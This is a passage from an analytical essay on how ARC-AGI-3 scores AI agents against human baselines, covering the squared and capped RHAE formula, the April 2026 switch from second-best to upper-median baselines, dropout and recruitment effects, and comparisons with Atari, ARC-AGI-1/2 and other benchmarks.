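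The action limit affects opening levels most, because their human counts can be very small. If the baseline is 5 actions, the agent has 25 to find out what the controls do. StochasticGoose made nearly 350 fruitless clicks in vc33 before it learned which parts of the screen responded and began using them. A limit of 25 actions would have stopped it long before then. It would have scored almost nothing on that level anyway, and the level carries little weight, but it would also have lost the chance to play the rest of the game.

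ARC Prize's later observations suggest that the problem is uncommon among the newest models, which tend to play at close to human efficiency once they understand a game. Counting the runs that have hit the limit would show whether this is true. A simple remedy would be to set the limit at five times the human count for the whole game instead of for each level. An agent could then use more actions on the level where it needed them and fewer on the others, while the maximum number of actions per game would stay the same.

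### Whether the score is close to pass or fail

Some readers of the launch paper objected that squaring and capping together make RHAE almost a yes-or-no test of whether a system plays as well as the human baseline. The score drops quickly below the baseline and hardly rises above it.

| AI actions compared with the human baseline | Plain ratio | Level score in RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 200% | 115% |
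| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |
| 10 times | 10% | 1% |

An agent that needs 50% more actions than the human on a level still gets 44% for it, so "almost yes or no" overstates how the score works for a single level. But the curve is lopsided, so ordinary variation between levels can leave a system that plays at human level on average well short of 100%. Suppose a player uses two-thirds of the baseline count on half the levels, by weight, and one and a half times the baseline on the other half. The player scores 115% on the first half and 44% on the second, for a total of about 80%. The plain ratio without a cap would give the same player 108%.

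ARC Prize defends squaring as a way to separate near-human play from much worse play. Squaring does this at the top of the scale, where it widens the gap between matching the human action count and needing twice as many actions from 50 points to 75. At the bottom, it narrows the gap between needing five times and ten times the human count from 10 points to 3.

All the frontier models scored near zero when the benchmark came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, published after the scoring changed, Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 0.50% to 0.40%. Differences this small are very weak evidence of which model learns better.

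Squaring the ratio also seems unnecessary for discouraging brute force. A program that needs a hundred times as many actions as the human scores 1% with the plain ratio and 0.01% with the squared one, and both are close to zero. Squaring takes the most points from agents that need between one and a half and three times the human count, and these agents have probably understood the game.

The case for the cap is stronger. When Ning and colleagues calculated their scores without any caps, GPT-6-Astra-Pro rose from 29.8 to 224.1 on the first five levels and Fable-5 from 36.4 to 156.3, although both models had solved only about a quarter of all the levels in the test. Without caps, GPT-6-Astra-Pro ranks first and Fable-5 only fourth. The human reference counts include failed attempts and resets, so a model that finds the answer early can use far fewer actions than the reference, and a few such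 levels then dominate the uncapped average.

Because of the cap, the score stops distinguishing systems once they are slightly better than the human baseline. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average when running in the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves. That run scored 98.6%. A model that used only 7% fewer actions than the baseline on every level would have scored 100%. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a benchmark meant to find what people can still do better than AI systems, but comparing two systems that both beat the human baseline requires the action counts themselves.

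ARC Prize's experience with GPT-6 Astra also partly answers the criticism that the formula produces a pass-or-fail result. Before the launch, the designers expected that AI systems able to finish a game would often need many more actions than people. This was true of brute-force programs. In frontier models, however, they saw what they call a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works generally plays it within the range of human efficiency. If so, much of the all-or-nothing quality comes from how these models play, and a gentler exponent would change their scores less than the critics suppose.

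The total score is an average over many games, so it can still take intermediate values. Under the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum.

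## Choosing the human reference number

Every ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the human baseline, h. Several people play each level and they use different numbers of actions, so someone has to reduce their counts to a single number. Because the formula squares the ratio, doubling h quadruples the score of any system that stays below the cap.

Suppose ten people finish a level on a first run, using 8, 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 34, 40, 55 and 200 actions, and an AI system finishes it in 30. The system's score for the level can be anything from 7% to the maximum of 115%:

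| Summary of the ten counts | Baseline | AI's level score | Extreme runs that can ruin the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8 | 7% | 1 |
| Second-best | 20 | 44% | 2 |
| Median | 29 | 93% | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 29.8 | 99% | 3 |
| Upper median | 30 | 100% | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 31.75 | 112% | 2 |
| Mean | 46.2 | 115% (the cap) | 1 |

The best, the second-best and the upper median are order statistics, meaning values at a fixed place in a sorted list, here the first, second and sixth. When there is an even number of counts, the ordinary median is the average of the middle two. The upper median is the higher of those two, so it is always a number of actions that somebody used. A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end of the list and averages the rest.

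The last column is a version of the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can shift a summary statistic arbitrarily far if those values are wrong. For the mean, that share is a single value, or a tenth of this sample. The player who took 200 actions accounts for 43% of the total, and without that player the mean would be 29.1 instead of 46.2. A single value can also distort the best run, because one lucky player can lower it to almost nothing. The upper median would become arbitrarily large only if half the players had extremely long runs.

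A baseline with a high breakdown point can still shift when one player's result changes. If the slowest player had got lucky and finished in 5 actions, the upper median would have dropped from 30 to 28 and the AI system's score from 100% to 87%. But if the second-place player had finished in 9 actions instead of 20, the score against the second-best run would have dropped from 44% to 9%.

### The April 2026 change

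ARC-AGI-3 first used the second-best human action count on each level as its baseline. This prevented a single unusually short run from setting the baseline, but two such runs could still distort it, and on some levels short runs depended on luck. After nearly a million scorecards on the public games, ARC Prize reported that on at least one level of one game, players could not work out the shortest route at the start, and an early choice could make the minimum number of actions impossible to achieve.

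In a level with four identical doors, a player who opens the right one first might need 12 actions, while everyone else needs 30. Each player has a one in four chance of being lucky. With ten players, there is a 76% chance that at least two are lucky, which makes the second-best count 12. With that count as the reference, an AI system that reasons perfectly but opens a wrong door scores (12/30)², or 16%. The upper median is 12 only if at least six players are lucky, which has a probability of 2%.

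The median corrects for luck less well when luck is common. With two doors instead of four, the second-best count is 12 in 99% of cases, and the upper median is 12 in 38%. The baseline then depends on whether most of the players happened to be lucky.

In April 2026, ARC Prize therefore replaced the second-best count with the median count among the people who finished the level. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

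ARC Prize put the net effect of the two changes at half a percentage point, for both humans and AI. The effect on AI was small because the frontier models of the time finished very few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline is. Even so, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 doubled from its launch value. A system that finished most levels inefficiently would gain much more. If the median on a level is one and a half times the second-best count, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the second-best player sees its score on that level rise from 25% to 56%.

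The half-point gain is harder to explain for human scores. In the example with ten players, the players' own average level score rises from 52% under the old rules to 84% under the new ones. Real players may differ less from one another, and runs that ended early would reduce the gain, but one would still expect it to exceed half a point. ARC Prize doesn't break down the half-point figure, so it probably shouldn't be used to convert old scores into new ones.

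The April revision of the benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, can also mislead people who want to recalculate scores. Its scoring section defines the baseline as the upper median, but a later section on human efficiency still gives the second-best playthrough as the official baseline. The later passage looks outdated, because the current scoring documentation also specifies the upper median.

That same section lists two stricter reference points. The optimal playthrough is an estimate of the fewest actions that someone who already understands the game would need. The best first-run playthrough combines the lowest action count anyone achieved on each level, so it may not match any one person's run. ARC Prize uses the gap between the two to estimate how many extra actions exploration takes even under the best circumstances. An AI system measured against the optimal playthrough would lose points for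 exploring at all, which seems wrong for a test of learning.

### How the number of players changes the standard

Another fault of a second-best baseline is that it gets stricter as more people take the test, even if luck plays no part. If everyone who could finish a level stood in a line from fastest to slowest, n people picked at random would divide the line into n + 1 stretches of equal average length. The kth fastest of them would therefore stand, on average, k/(n + 1) of the way along the line.

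For the second-best player this is 2/(n + 1). With ten players the baseline comes from about the fastest 18% of people, and with a hundred from the fastest 2%. An AI system's score would go down simply because the organizers had recruited more people. The median stays close to the halfway point:

| People who finished the level | Average position of the second-best | Average position of the upper median |
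|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 54 | 4% | 51% |

This difference matters in practice for ARC-AGI-3. Most of the public games had between 10 and 15 players, but the game lp85 had 54. If all 54 finished its first level, the second-best rule would have set a far higher standard there than in the other games, only because more people played it.

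The second-best rule also set an uneven standard within a game. Fewer people finish each successive level, so the baseline would have come from exceptionally fast players on the early levels and fairly ordinary finishers on the late ones. The upper median varies much less, although it leans towards slower players when the number of finishers is small and even.

When only two or three people complete a game, the two rules pick the same person. ARC Prize lists five such public games: bp35, sp80, g50t, ka59 and su15. The April change therefore cannot have altered the baseline on the last levels of these games, which carry the most weight.

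### People who gave up

The baseline includes only people who finished the level, because anyone who gave up or got stuck has no final action count. The people who give up are probably mostly those who would have needed many actions, so excluding them not only shrinks the sample but also skews it toward people who needed fewer.

The effect can be large. If the five slowest of the ten players in the first example had given up, the remaining counts would be 8, 20, 22, 25 and 28, with a median of 22. The AI system that took 30 actions would then score 54% instead of 100%, even though the ten people would be no better at the game.

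The selection gets stronger as a game goes on. Thirteen people started su15, and only three got past its fourth level. Those three alone set the baselines for levels 5 to 9, which carry 78% of the game's weight, so a system's score on su15 mostly compares it with the game's three best players.

In a forum post about the paper, a reader called momom2 objected that ARC Prize defines 100% as the median among the successes without asking how well people do on average. The reader estimated from the published graphs, with help from an AI model, that an average human would score between 40% and 80%. The estimate is rough, but the average must be below 100%. The ten finishers in the example average 84% against their own median, because slow runs lose more than the capped fast runs gain. Each person who gives up adds a zero, which lowers the average further.

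ARC Prize can reply that it never meant to measure the average visitor. Its scoring documentation describes the upper median as reflecting "typical proficient human performance", and someone who never solved a level can't show how many actions it takes to solve. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark meant to test whether AI learns as efficiently as people who succeed. But the reference is then the median among people who finished the level, and summaries of the results can easily mislabel it "the median human". On late levels, the median finisher may be well above the middle of everyone who started playing.

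A median over everyone who tried, with each unfinished run counted as infinitely long, would avoid the selection, but it gives a usable number only when more than half the players finish. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half completed the last level. In four more, exactly half did, so the upper median would be an unfinished run. Only the other six games would have a usable number for their last level.

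### Using the unfinished runs

An unfinished run still gives a lower bound, since a player who gave up after 40 actions would have needed more than 40 to finish. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Censoring is common in medical studies because some patients are still alive when the study ends. The standard tool for handling it is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each person only for as long as they were observed.

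Suppose that six of ten players finish a level, after 8, 20, 25, 30, 34 and 55 actions, and that the other four give up after 22, 28, 40 and 200. The estimator goes through the finishing times in order and keeps track of the share of players who have not yet finished:

- At 8 actions, one of ten players finishes, which leaves 90%.
- At 20, one of the remaining nine finishes, which leaves 80%.
- At 25, seven are still playing because one gave up at 22. One of them finishes, and 80% × 6/7 leaves 69%.
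- At 30, five are still playing. One finishes, and 69% × 4/5 leaves 55%.
- At 34, four are still playing. One finishes, and 55% × 3/4 leaves 41%.

The share drops below half at 34 actions, so the estimated median is 34. The upper median of the six finishers is 30. If the four people who gave up count as infinitely slow, the upper median of all ten is 55. An AI system that took 40 actions would get a level score of 56% with a baseline of 30, 72% with 34, and 115% with 55.

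The estimate of 34 assumes that someone who gives up at 28 actions had the same prospects as the others still playing at that point. This is doubtful for puzzle games, since people tend to leave when they are stuck. If those who leave are slower than those who stay, 34 is too low. The estimate of 55 makes the most pessimistic assumption, that no one who gave up would ever have finished. The two numbers give a sensible range for the median player. Neither method produces a median for a level like the last one of bp35, which 2 of 14 people finished, unless most of the others gave up very early. For such a level, it is better to recruit more players or redesign it.

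A comparison can also include everyone if it ranks runs instead of dividing action counts. *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes small programs to model each game, compares the agent with every usable human first run of the same game, 340 runs in all. The run with more completed levels ranks higher. If two runs completed the same number, the one that used fewer actions up to its last completed level ranks higher. The agent gets one point for each human run it beats and half a point for a tie. The score averages these points within each game, then across the 25 games.

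This measure gives weak systems more credit than RHAE does. *Tycho* lists an agent called OpenClaw, running on Opus 4.7, which has an RHAE of 5.2% on the public games but a human rank of 16%. Many of the people it beat had got stuck early, and RHAE excludes such people. The two measures can also rank systems differently. A system called Vision scores slightly lower on RHAE than an earlier agent by the researcher Sergey Rodionov (63.2% against 63.7%), but has a higher human rank (68% against 63%).

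A drawback of ranking is that an agent that completes one more level than a human run always ranks above it, even if the agent used a hundred times as many actions. The result also isn't any person's percentile, because the released files don't show which runs in different games came from the same participant, so nobody can calculate how one person did across the benchmark.

### How uncertain the baseline is

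Ten people are a small sample, and a different ten would have produced a different baseline. The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate how different. You draw ten counts at random from the original ten, putting each back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. You then record the upper median of the new list and repeat the process several thousand times.

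For the counts in the first example, the middle 95% of the results runs from 22 to 55 actions. The AI system that took 30 actions has a level score of 100%, with an interval from 54% to the cap of 115%. The second-best count is less stable in relative terms. Its interval runs from 8 to 28 actions, which gives scores from 7% to 87%.

The bootstrap fails when only two people finish a level, as on the last levels of sp80 and bp35, because resampling two numbers can't show how far off they might be. The upper median is then the slower person's count. If the two people took 20 and 28 actions, an AI system that takes 30 gets 87%, but if the slower person wandered around and took 200, the system gets the maximum. The median's breakdown point is one half, so with two people a single unusual result can distort it. The robustness that justified using the median is therefore missing on the levels where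 a game has the least data and the highest weights.

A level needs at least six finishers before its data can support a 95% interval for the median, even one that stretches from the fastest run to the slowest. Each finisher is equally likely to be faster or slower than the true median of all possible finishers. The range of observed counts misses that median only if every finisher falls on the same side of it. With n finishers, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for two finishers, 6% for five and 3% for six. By ARC Prize's counts, 12 of the 25 public games had six or more people finish the last level.

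Errors in hundreds of baselines partly cancel when ARC Prize averages over levels and games, but not completely, because the scoring formula is not linear. Suppose the true median on a set of levels is 30, but the measured baseline is 20 on half of them and 40 on the other half. An agent that always takes 60 actions should get 25%, but it gets 11% on half the levels and 44% on the rest, an average of 28%. An agent that always takes 30 actions should get 100%, but it averages 80%, because the cap limits what it gains where the baseline is too high. Noisy baselines slightly raise the scores of slow agents and lower the scores of agents near human level by a larger amount.

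Every system is scored against the same human baselines, so errors in the baselines affect which of two systems ranks higher less than they affect whether either has passed the human reference. Bootstrapping the whole benchmark would measure both effects. This would involve resampling whole human runs within each game, including unfinished ones, then recalculating every baseline and rescoring the AI systems. Runs should be kept whole because a player who is slow on one level is probably slow on the next. ARC Prize has released 342 step-by-step human replays, which make this possible for the public games. Official scores come from the semi-private games, which would need the same analysis.

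In *Tycho*, the preferred setup, in which the main model can call on a second one to build the program, scored 9.4 points higher than the same model without such programs, with an interval from 4.0 to 15.8. *Tycho* calculates its intervals by redrawing games, so they show how much the result depends on the particular 25 games in the public set. They don't include uncertainty in the human baselines, which the calculation treats as known exactly.

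The choice of human reference hardly matters for the strongest systems on the public games. Running on Opus 5, Tycho used 38.8% of the total human baseline and reached the cap on 171 of 183 levels. It also matched or beat the best human run in every game under the ranking rule above, so a stricter human reference would not have ranked it below people. The choice matters most for systems that need between the best human count and a few times the median.

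### Reference numbers in other benchmarks

Researchers were dividing machine results by human ones long before ARC-AGI-3. In work on Atari video games, the usual measure was the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent's points − random player's points) ÷ (human's points − random player's points)

A value of 0 means the agent did no better than random button presses, and 1 means it matched the human. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), the DeepMind paper that made the measure popular, the human was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The agent had trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. The ratio therefore compared the two players' skill after practice and did not measure how efficiently either had learned.

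Atari researchers faced the same tradeoff between the mean and the median when they summarized scores over dozens of games. A single game in which an agent got 50 times the human score could dominate the mean, while the median would not change if the agent scored zero in almost half the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. It also recommended bootstrap intervals, because researchers often had only a few runs per game.

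Their proposal concerns the agent's scores, but the interquartile mean would also work for human action counts. For the ten counts in the first example it is 29.6, very close to the median. Its breakdown point is lower than the median's, at a quarter of the data, but it varies less from sample to sample because it uses the middle five or six runs instead of one or two. It would be a good alternative to the upper median with ten finishers, but not with two or three, because there would be nothing to trim.

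The puzzle benchmark by Ning and colleagues sets the reference for each level at the mean action count over successful plays by team members who had not seen the rules. Like ARC-AGI-3, it leaves out people who failed, which makes the reference stricter. But one long run can raise the mean a great deal, which makes the reference more lenient. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without the individual counts.

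Ning and colleagues also score the models against the smallest possible number of actions, which their software provides for every level. On the first five levels, Anthropic's Fable-5 leads Opus-5 by 36.4 to 30.6 against the human mean, but Opus-5 leads by 21.2 to 20.9 against the optimal count. That 0.3-point lead is well within the variation between runs, so the results suggest that changing the denominator removes Fable-5's lead of nearly six points rather than reversing the order.

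Other designers prefer people who have practised the task. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had people carry out 140 tasks, such as returning an item to a shop, on copies of websites. Each person did a task once with only the instructions, then repeated it immediately after a reset. The second attempt is the reference for efficiency. They suggest measuring how many of an agent's successes take no more than one, two or three times as many steps as the person's second attempt.

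On unmodified websites, people used a median of 37 browser events, such as clicks and keystrokes, on their first attempt and 26.5 on their second. Under ARC Prize's formula, a first attempt at the median would score 51% against a second attempt at the median. A reference based on practised people is sensible for office work, where an employer cares about how an experienced person performs. It would be a poor reference for learning efficiency, because it would exclude most of the human exploration while still counting the agent's.

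Yin and colleagues also checked how much the reference depends on the person. For 35 combinations of task and website condition, someone else made a second pair of recordings. On the practised attempts, the median ratio between the two people's event counts was 1.58, and the counts were within a factor of 1.25 of each other in only 29% of cases. Some of this difference must come from typing and scrolling habits, since the comparison used raw events. Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.58 would turn a score of 100% into 40% under a squared formula, so one person's run is a weak basis for a baseline, even after practice.

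According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper that tests one agent on several kinds of game, the benchmark GameWorld reports results for two human players, both computer science graduate students, who each attempted all 170 tasks. VISTA uses the less experienced of the two as its human reference. AI GameStore, another collection of games, recruited 106 people online and uses the median score of those who played each game. Every player gets a score in points, so the median includes even those who did badly, whereas a median of the number of actions needed to finish would leave out players who didn't finish.

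The easiest option is to skip the human study. AGI Maze, a set of grid labyrinths, has a step budget for each labyrinth but no human baseline. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, used 70% of the budget as the reference and otherwise scored runs much as ARC Prize does, with a cap at 100%. The 70% figure comes from one experienced player who knew the mechanics and tried eight new labyrinths. The player needed 62% of the budget on average and went slightly over 70% only once.

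Rodionov chose the reference after looking at results, and describes it as a pragmatic threshold rather than a measured human baseline. The paper also reports how other values affect the scores of two versions of an agent, one told to keep working until the task is done and one told to stop and report whenever it is unsure. In one condition, where both ran on GPT-5.5 and practised on tutorials first, the cautious version leads by 47.9 to 47.7 when the reference is 60% of the budget. When the reference is 80%, the persistent version leads by 67.1 to 65.8. Raising the reference adds almost 20 points to both scores, far more than the difference between them.

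## Recruiting people, selecting tasks and the meaning of "100% human"

A human baseline also depends on who played, what the organizers paid them for and which games the designers kept afterwards. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, but in its data on the public games, most attempts ended before the last level. Both can be true because the 100% figure describes what a group of about ten people can do between them, rather than what each person can do alone.

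### The San Francisco study

People had already played the 2025 preview games online, but ARC Prize decided not to build baselines from their results. Some players may have tried a game anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded run may not have been their first attempt. ARC Prize therefore planned a controlled study of more than 200 people and eventually tested more than twice that many.

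According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. Sessions took place on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, which gave the game designers quick feedback on new games. In a 90-minute session, each participant played a series of candidate games, with one attempt at each. Participants could restart the current level but couldn't return to one they had finished. After 20 minutes on a game they got a prompt to wrap up, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them.

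The study recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, or about 428 hours of play. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes overall, 8.1 minutes when successful and 5.9 minutes when unsuccessful.

The paper gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's article on the human data gives 458, and neither explains the difference. The paper also reports about nine games per session, but its total of 2,893 attempts by 486 people works out to only about six each. Part of this gap may come from the definition of an attempt, which requires more than 30 actions, so a game that someone quit after a few key presses would not appear in the data. If that happened often, the completion rates leave out some of the quickest failures and slightly overstate how well people did.

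ARC Prize did not select participants for any skill, and they varied in age, education, income and occupation. But they were not a random sample of the population. The sessions were held in one city on weekdays, a schedule that probably suited people without regular working hours, and Chollet has said that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or underemployed. ARC Prize calls the study "controlled" in one place and the testers of each game a "small uncontrolled panel" in another. Presumably "controlled" refers to the testing conditions and "uncontrolled" to the mix of people.

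### Paying people for each game they finish

Participants got between $115 and $140 for attending, plus $5 for every game they finished. The bonus gives people a reason to try, but in a session of fixed length it also gives them a reason to skip hard games.

Suppose an easy game takes 8 minutes and a participant has an 80% chance of finishing it. At $5 per finished game, the participant earns an average of 50 cents a minute. A hard game that takes 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of success, earns them 7.5 cents a minute. If there are always more easy games to come, a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should stay with a game only while the chance of finishing it in the next minute is at least 10%, because a 10% chance of $5 matches the 50 cents a minute from easy games. Someone who is stuck but still learning will often have less than a 10% chance.

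*ARC-AGI-3* describes a small group of participants who did behave this way, cycling rapidly through the games and abandoning the harder ones to attempt more of the easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misinterpretation of the incentives, but these participants seem to have understood the incentives fairly accurately. The paper does not give the number of excluded sessions or the rule for excluding them.

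The bonus was probably a weak motive for most people. Someone who plays nine games and finishes 42% of them, the rate on the public games, earns about $19 in bonuses on top of roughly $130. But people did give up early. At least half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before the 20-minute prompt. The end of the session must have cut some of these short, but it can't account for most of them because each session included several games.

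The payment scheme could have moved the baseline in either direction. Early quitting lowers the completion rate and removes slow players, which makes the baseline stricter for AI systems. But the bonus rewards players for taking less time, not for using fewer actions. Clicking around may be faster than thinking, but it uses more actions, which makes the baseline more lenient. One person who believed they had been a tester recalled getting through 25 games in a session and feeling that the pay favoured speed over saving actions. This is a single anonymous recollection, but the scheme as ARC Prize describes it would have that effect.

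A simple alternative is to give everyone the same number of games and enough time to play them, so that no one can play more games by leaving one early. A bonus for using few actions would be more questionable, because it would reveal how the scoring works, and ARC Prize doesn't mention saving actions in its prompt for AI systems.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the same 25 public games, fixed the number of games per participant. It recruited paid participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and asked each to complete three games while describing their thoughts aloud. Participants first had to pass a practice level that checked whether they were paying attention. The instructions told them to prioritize detailed commentary over finishing quickly.

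Liu and colleagues collected 144 successful runs from 64 people, with an average of about 950 actions per run. These recordings are useful for studying how people form and revise beliefs about a game, but they would make a doubtful baseline for action efficiency because talking while playing may make people more careful or distract them. The collection also contains only successful runs, so it can't be used to independently check how many people finish each game.

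### Two finishers out of about ten

ARC Prize admitted a game to the benchmark only if at least two people had independently finished every level on their first run. About ten people tried each game. Games that failed went back to their developers, who studied where players had dropped out and watched replays to find out why. Of the 414 candidates, 135 ended up in the benchmark.

The rule is good at catching broken games. If two strangers can finish a game without instructions, it has a solution that people can discover. But the rule is not a strict test of whether a game is easy. If a share p of the population can finish a game and n people try it, the probability that at least two of them finish is:

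1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The first subtracted term is the chance that nobody finishes, and the second is the chance that exactly one person does. With ten players and a game that only 10% of people can finish, these are 35% and 39%, so the game has a 26% chance of passing.

| Share of people who can finish the game | Chance that at least two of ten do |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
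| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 42% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

A game is also more likely to pass when more people play it. If 10% of people can finish a game, it has a 42% chance of passing with 14 players, the number for bp35, and a 98% chance with 54, the number for lp85. A rule requiring a minimum share of finishers, such as three in ten, would not become so much easier to satisfy as more people played.

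Retesting gives a hard game more chances to pass. If a developer revised such a game without making it easier, and ten new people tried it, the chance of passing at least once in the two rounds would be 46%. Most revisions presumably make games easier, since the developers have seen where people got stuck, so the 46% figure overstates the problem. But some games will still pass on a second try only because their testers were luckier.

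The same chance effects inflate the published completion rates. Among games that 10% of people can finish, those that pass with ten players have an average of 2.3 finishers, which suggests a completion rate of 23%. The data used to admit games therefore tend to make them look easier than they are, especially those that only just passed. Two of 14 players finished bp35, so even without the selection effect, a standard 95% interval for the share of people who can finish it runs from 2% to 43%. Testing the admitted games on a new group of people would remove the bias.

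The admission rule also guarantees the figure of 100%, so the figure doesn't measure people's ability. ARC Prize excluded or revised every game that fewer than two people finished, so the remaining games would all be "solvable by humans" however skilled the testers were. With weaker testers, the benchmark would have had easier games.

This is a sensible way to build a test of the gap between people and machines, and ARC Prize is open about it. But the rule doesn't show that a typical person can finish the games, let alone that any one person could finish all of them.

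### How many people finish

ARC Prize has released completion data for the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The game lp85 accounted for 54 of the attempts and had a low completion rate, but giving every game equal weight only raises the figure to 45%.

Completion rates varied widely between games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did. Sixteen of the 25 games were finished by five or more people, which fits ARC Prize's description of five or more as typical.

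The completion rate also doesn't show how far people got. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels, so most of them had learned a good deal about the game before they got stuck. In ka59, three of the ten players failed to complete even the tutorial level. ARC Prize notes that in cd82, two of 11 players never got past level 2, but most of those who did went on to finish. An early obstacle like this separates people who understand the basic idea of the game from those who don't, while the late levels of bp35 seem hard even for people who understand how that game works.

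Completion rates on the 110 hidden games may well be lower, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI. The released human data covers only the public games, so outsiders can't check how much harder the hidden ones are.

The launch publicity compared people and AI systems using different measures. According to the paper's abstract, humans can solve 100% of the games, while frontier AI systems score below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the AI figure is a single system's RHAE. The Decoder warned at the time that the two were not on the same scale. The gap was real, because the models finished hardly any levels, but it would have been smaller on a single scale.

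The natural comparison for a model's RHAE is an average person's, which momom2 roughly estimates at 40% to 80%. Completion data can narrow this range slightly. RHAE caps a game score at the weighted share of levels finished, and ARC Prize lists how far each player got in the five public games that had exactly ten players (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33). If all these players had earned the maximum score for every level they finished, their average would have been 67%. The true average is lower, since many finishers must have used more actions than the median. These five games were also easier than most, with 56% of attempts reaching the end. The upper part of the range therefore looks unlikely, even for the public games.

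Neither the 100% for solvability nor a RHAE of 100% therefore describes an average participant.

### The human scores on the earlier puzzles

The same confusion arose with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, where answers are either right or wrong. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, even though the second set of puzzles was considerably harder for people.

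The ARC-AGI-1 figure came from individuals. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people attempted the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. These two were almost certainly not typical. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the public tasks to 1,729 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each worker got five randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit per task. Workers earned $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly selected task and described the solution adequately. Because the number of tasks was fixed, nobody could earn more by skipping the hard ones.

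The crowd workers solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. With two attempts per task, the number allowed for AI systems, they averaged 72.6% and 60.2%. Yet for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the task solved it. The human score on the evaluation tasks is therefore 64% if one averages people's results, or 99% if one counts every task that anyone solved.

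LeGris and colleagues also dealt more openly with people who gave up. About a quarter of participants in the evaluation phase left before finishing their five tasks. The researchers recalculated the average twice, assuming first that these people would have failed every remaining task and then that they would have solved them all. This gave averages of 55.9% and 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. Neither assumption is realistic, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, but the range shows how much the dropouts could matter. ARC Prize could do something similar for the sessions it excluded from the ARC-AGI-3 study.

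Participants' success rates varied far more than chance would explain. In the evaluation phase, 34% of participants solved every task they tried, and 17% solved none. If everyone had the average 64% chance of solving each of five tasks, only 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of those who solved none had left after one or two tasks, which exaggerates the contrast, but the average still describes few participants well.

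ARC Prize ran its own study for ARC-AGI-2. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page describes live testing with members of the public in San Diego, and Chollet and colleagues report 407 participants in 515 sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes and $5 for each task solved, much as in the later study. On average, 9 or 10 people attempted each task, and ARC Prize excluded tasks that fewer than two of them solved within two attempts.

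About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid. These tasks met the rule if two people had each solved at least one of the grids, so a task could pass this stage without anyone having solved all of it. However, two further testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) announced that the new benchmark kept "the same relative ease for humans". The available figures for average performance don't support this very well:

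| Human result on ARC-AGI-2 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts on the final tasks, aggregated by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts on the final tasks, counted by test grid |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate test grids, including rejected ones |
| 60% | Average human score given by the research group Epoch AI |
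| About 53% | Average on the semi-private tasks, by an outside reanalysis |

The lowest figure comes from a reader who estimated from a published chart that about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private task. Dividing by the number who tried gives an average of 53% if nine people tried each task, or 48% if ten did. Both numbers in the division are approximate, but the estimate covers the tasks that ARC Prize uses to score frontier models. The averages of 66% and 75% appear to include the much easier public training tasks, which would explain why they are higher.

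When AI systems can be said to have caught up depends on which of these figures is used. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%, below all of them. Faisal reports that the December 2026 winner scored 91.25%, which is above every average in the table but still below the "human panel". A comparison with the panel alone would not show when AI systems overtook the average tester.

### What a report on a human baseline should include

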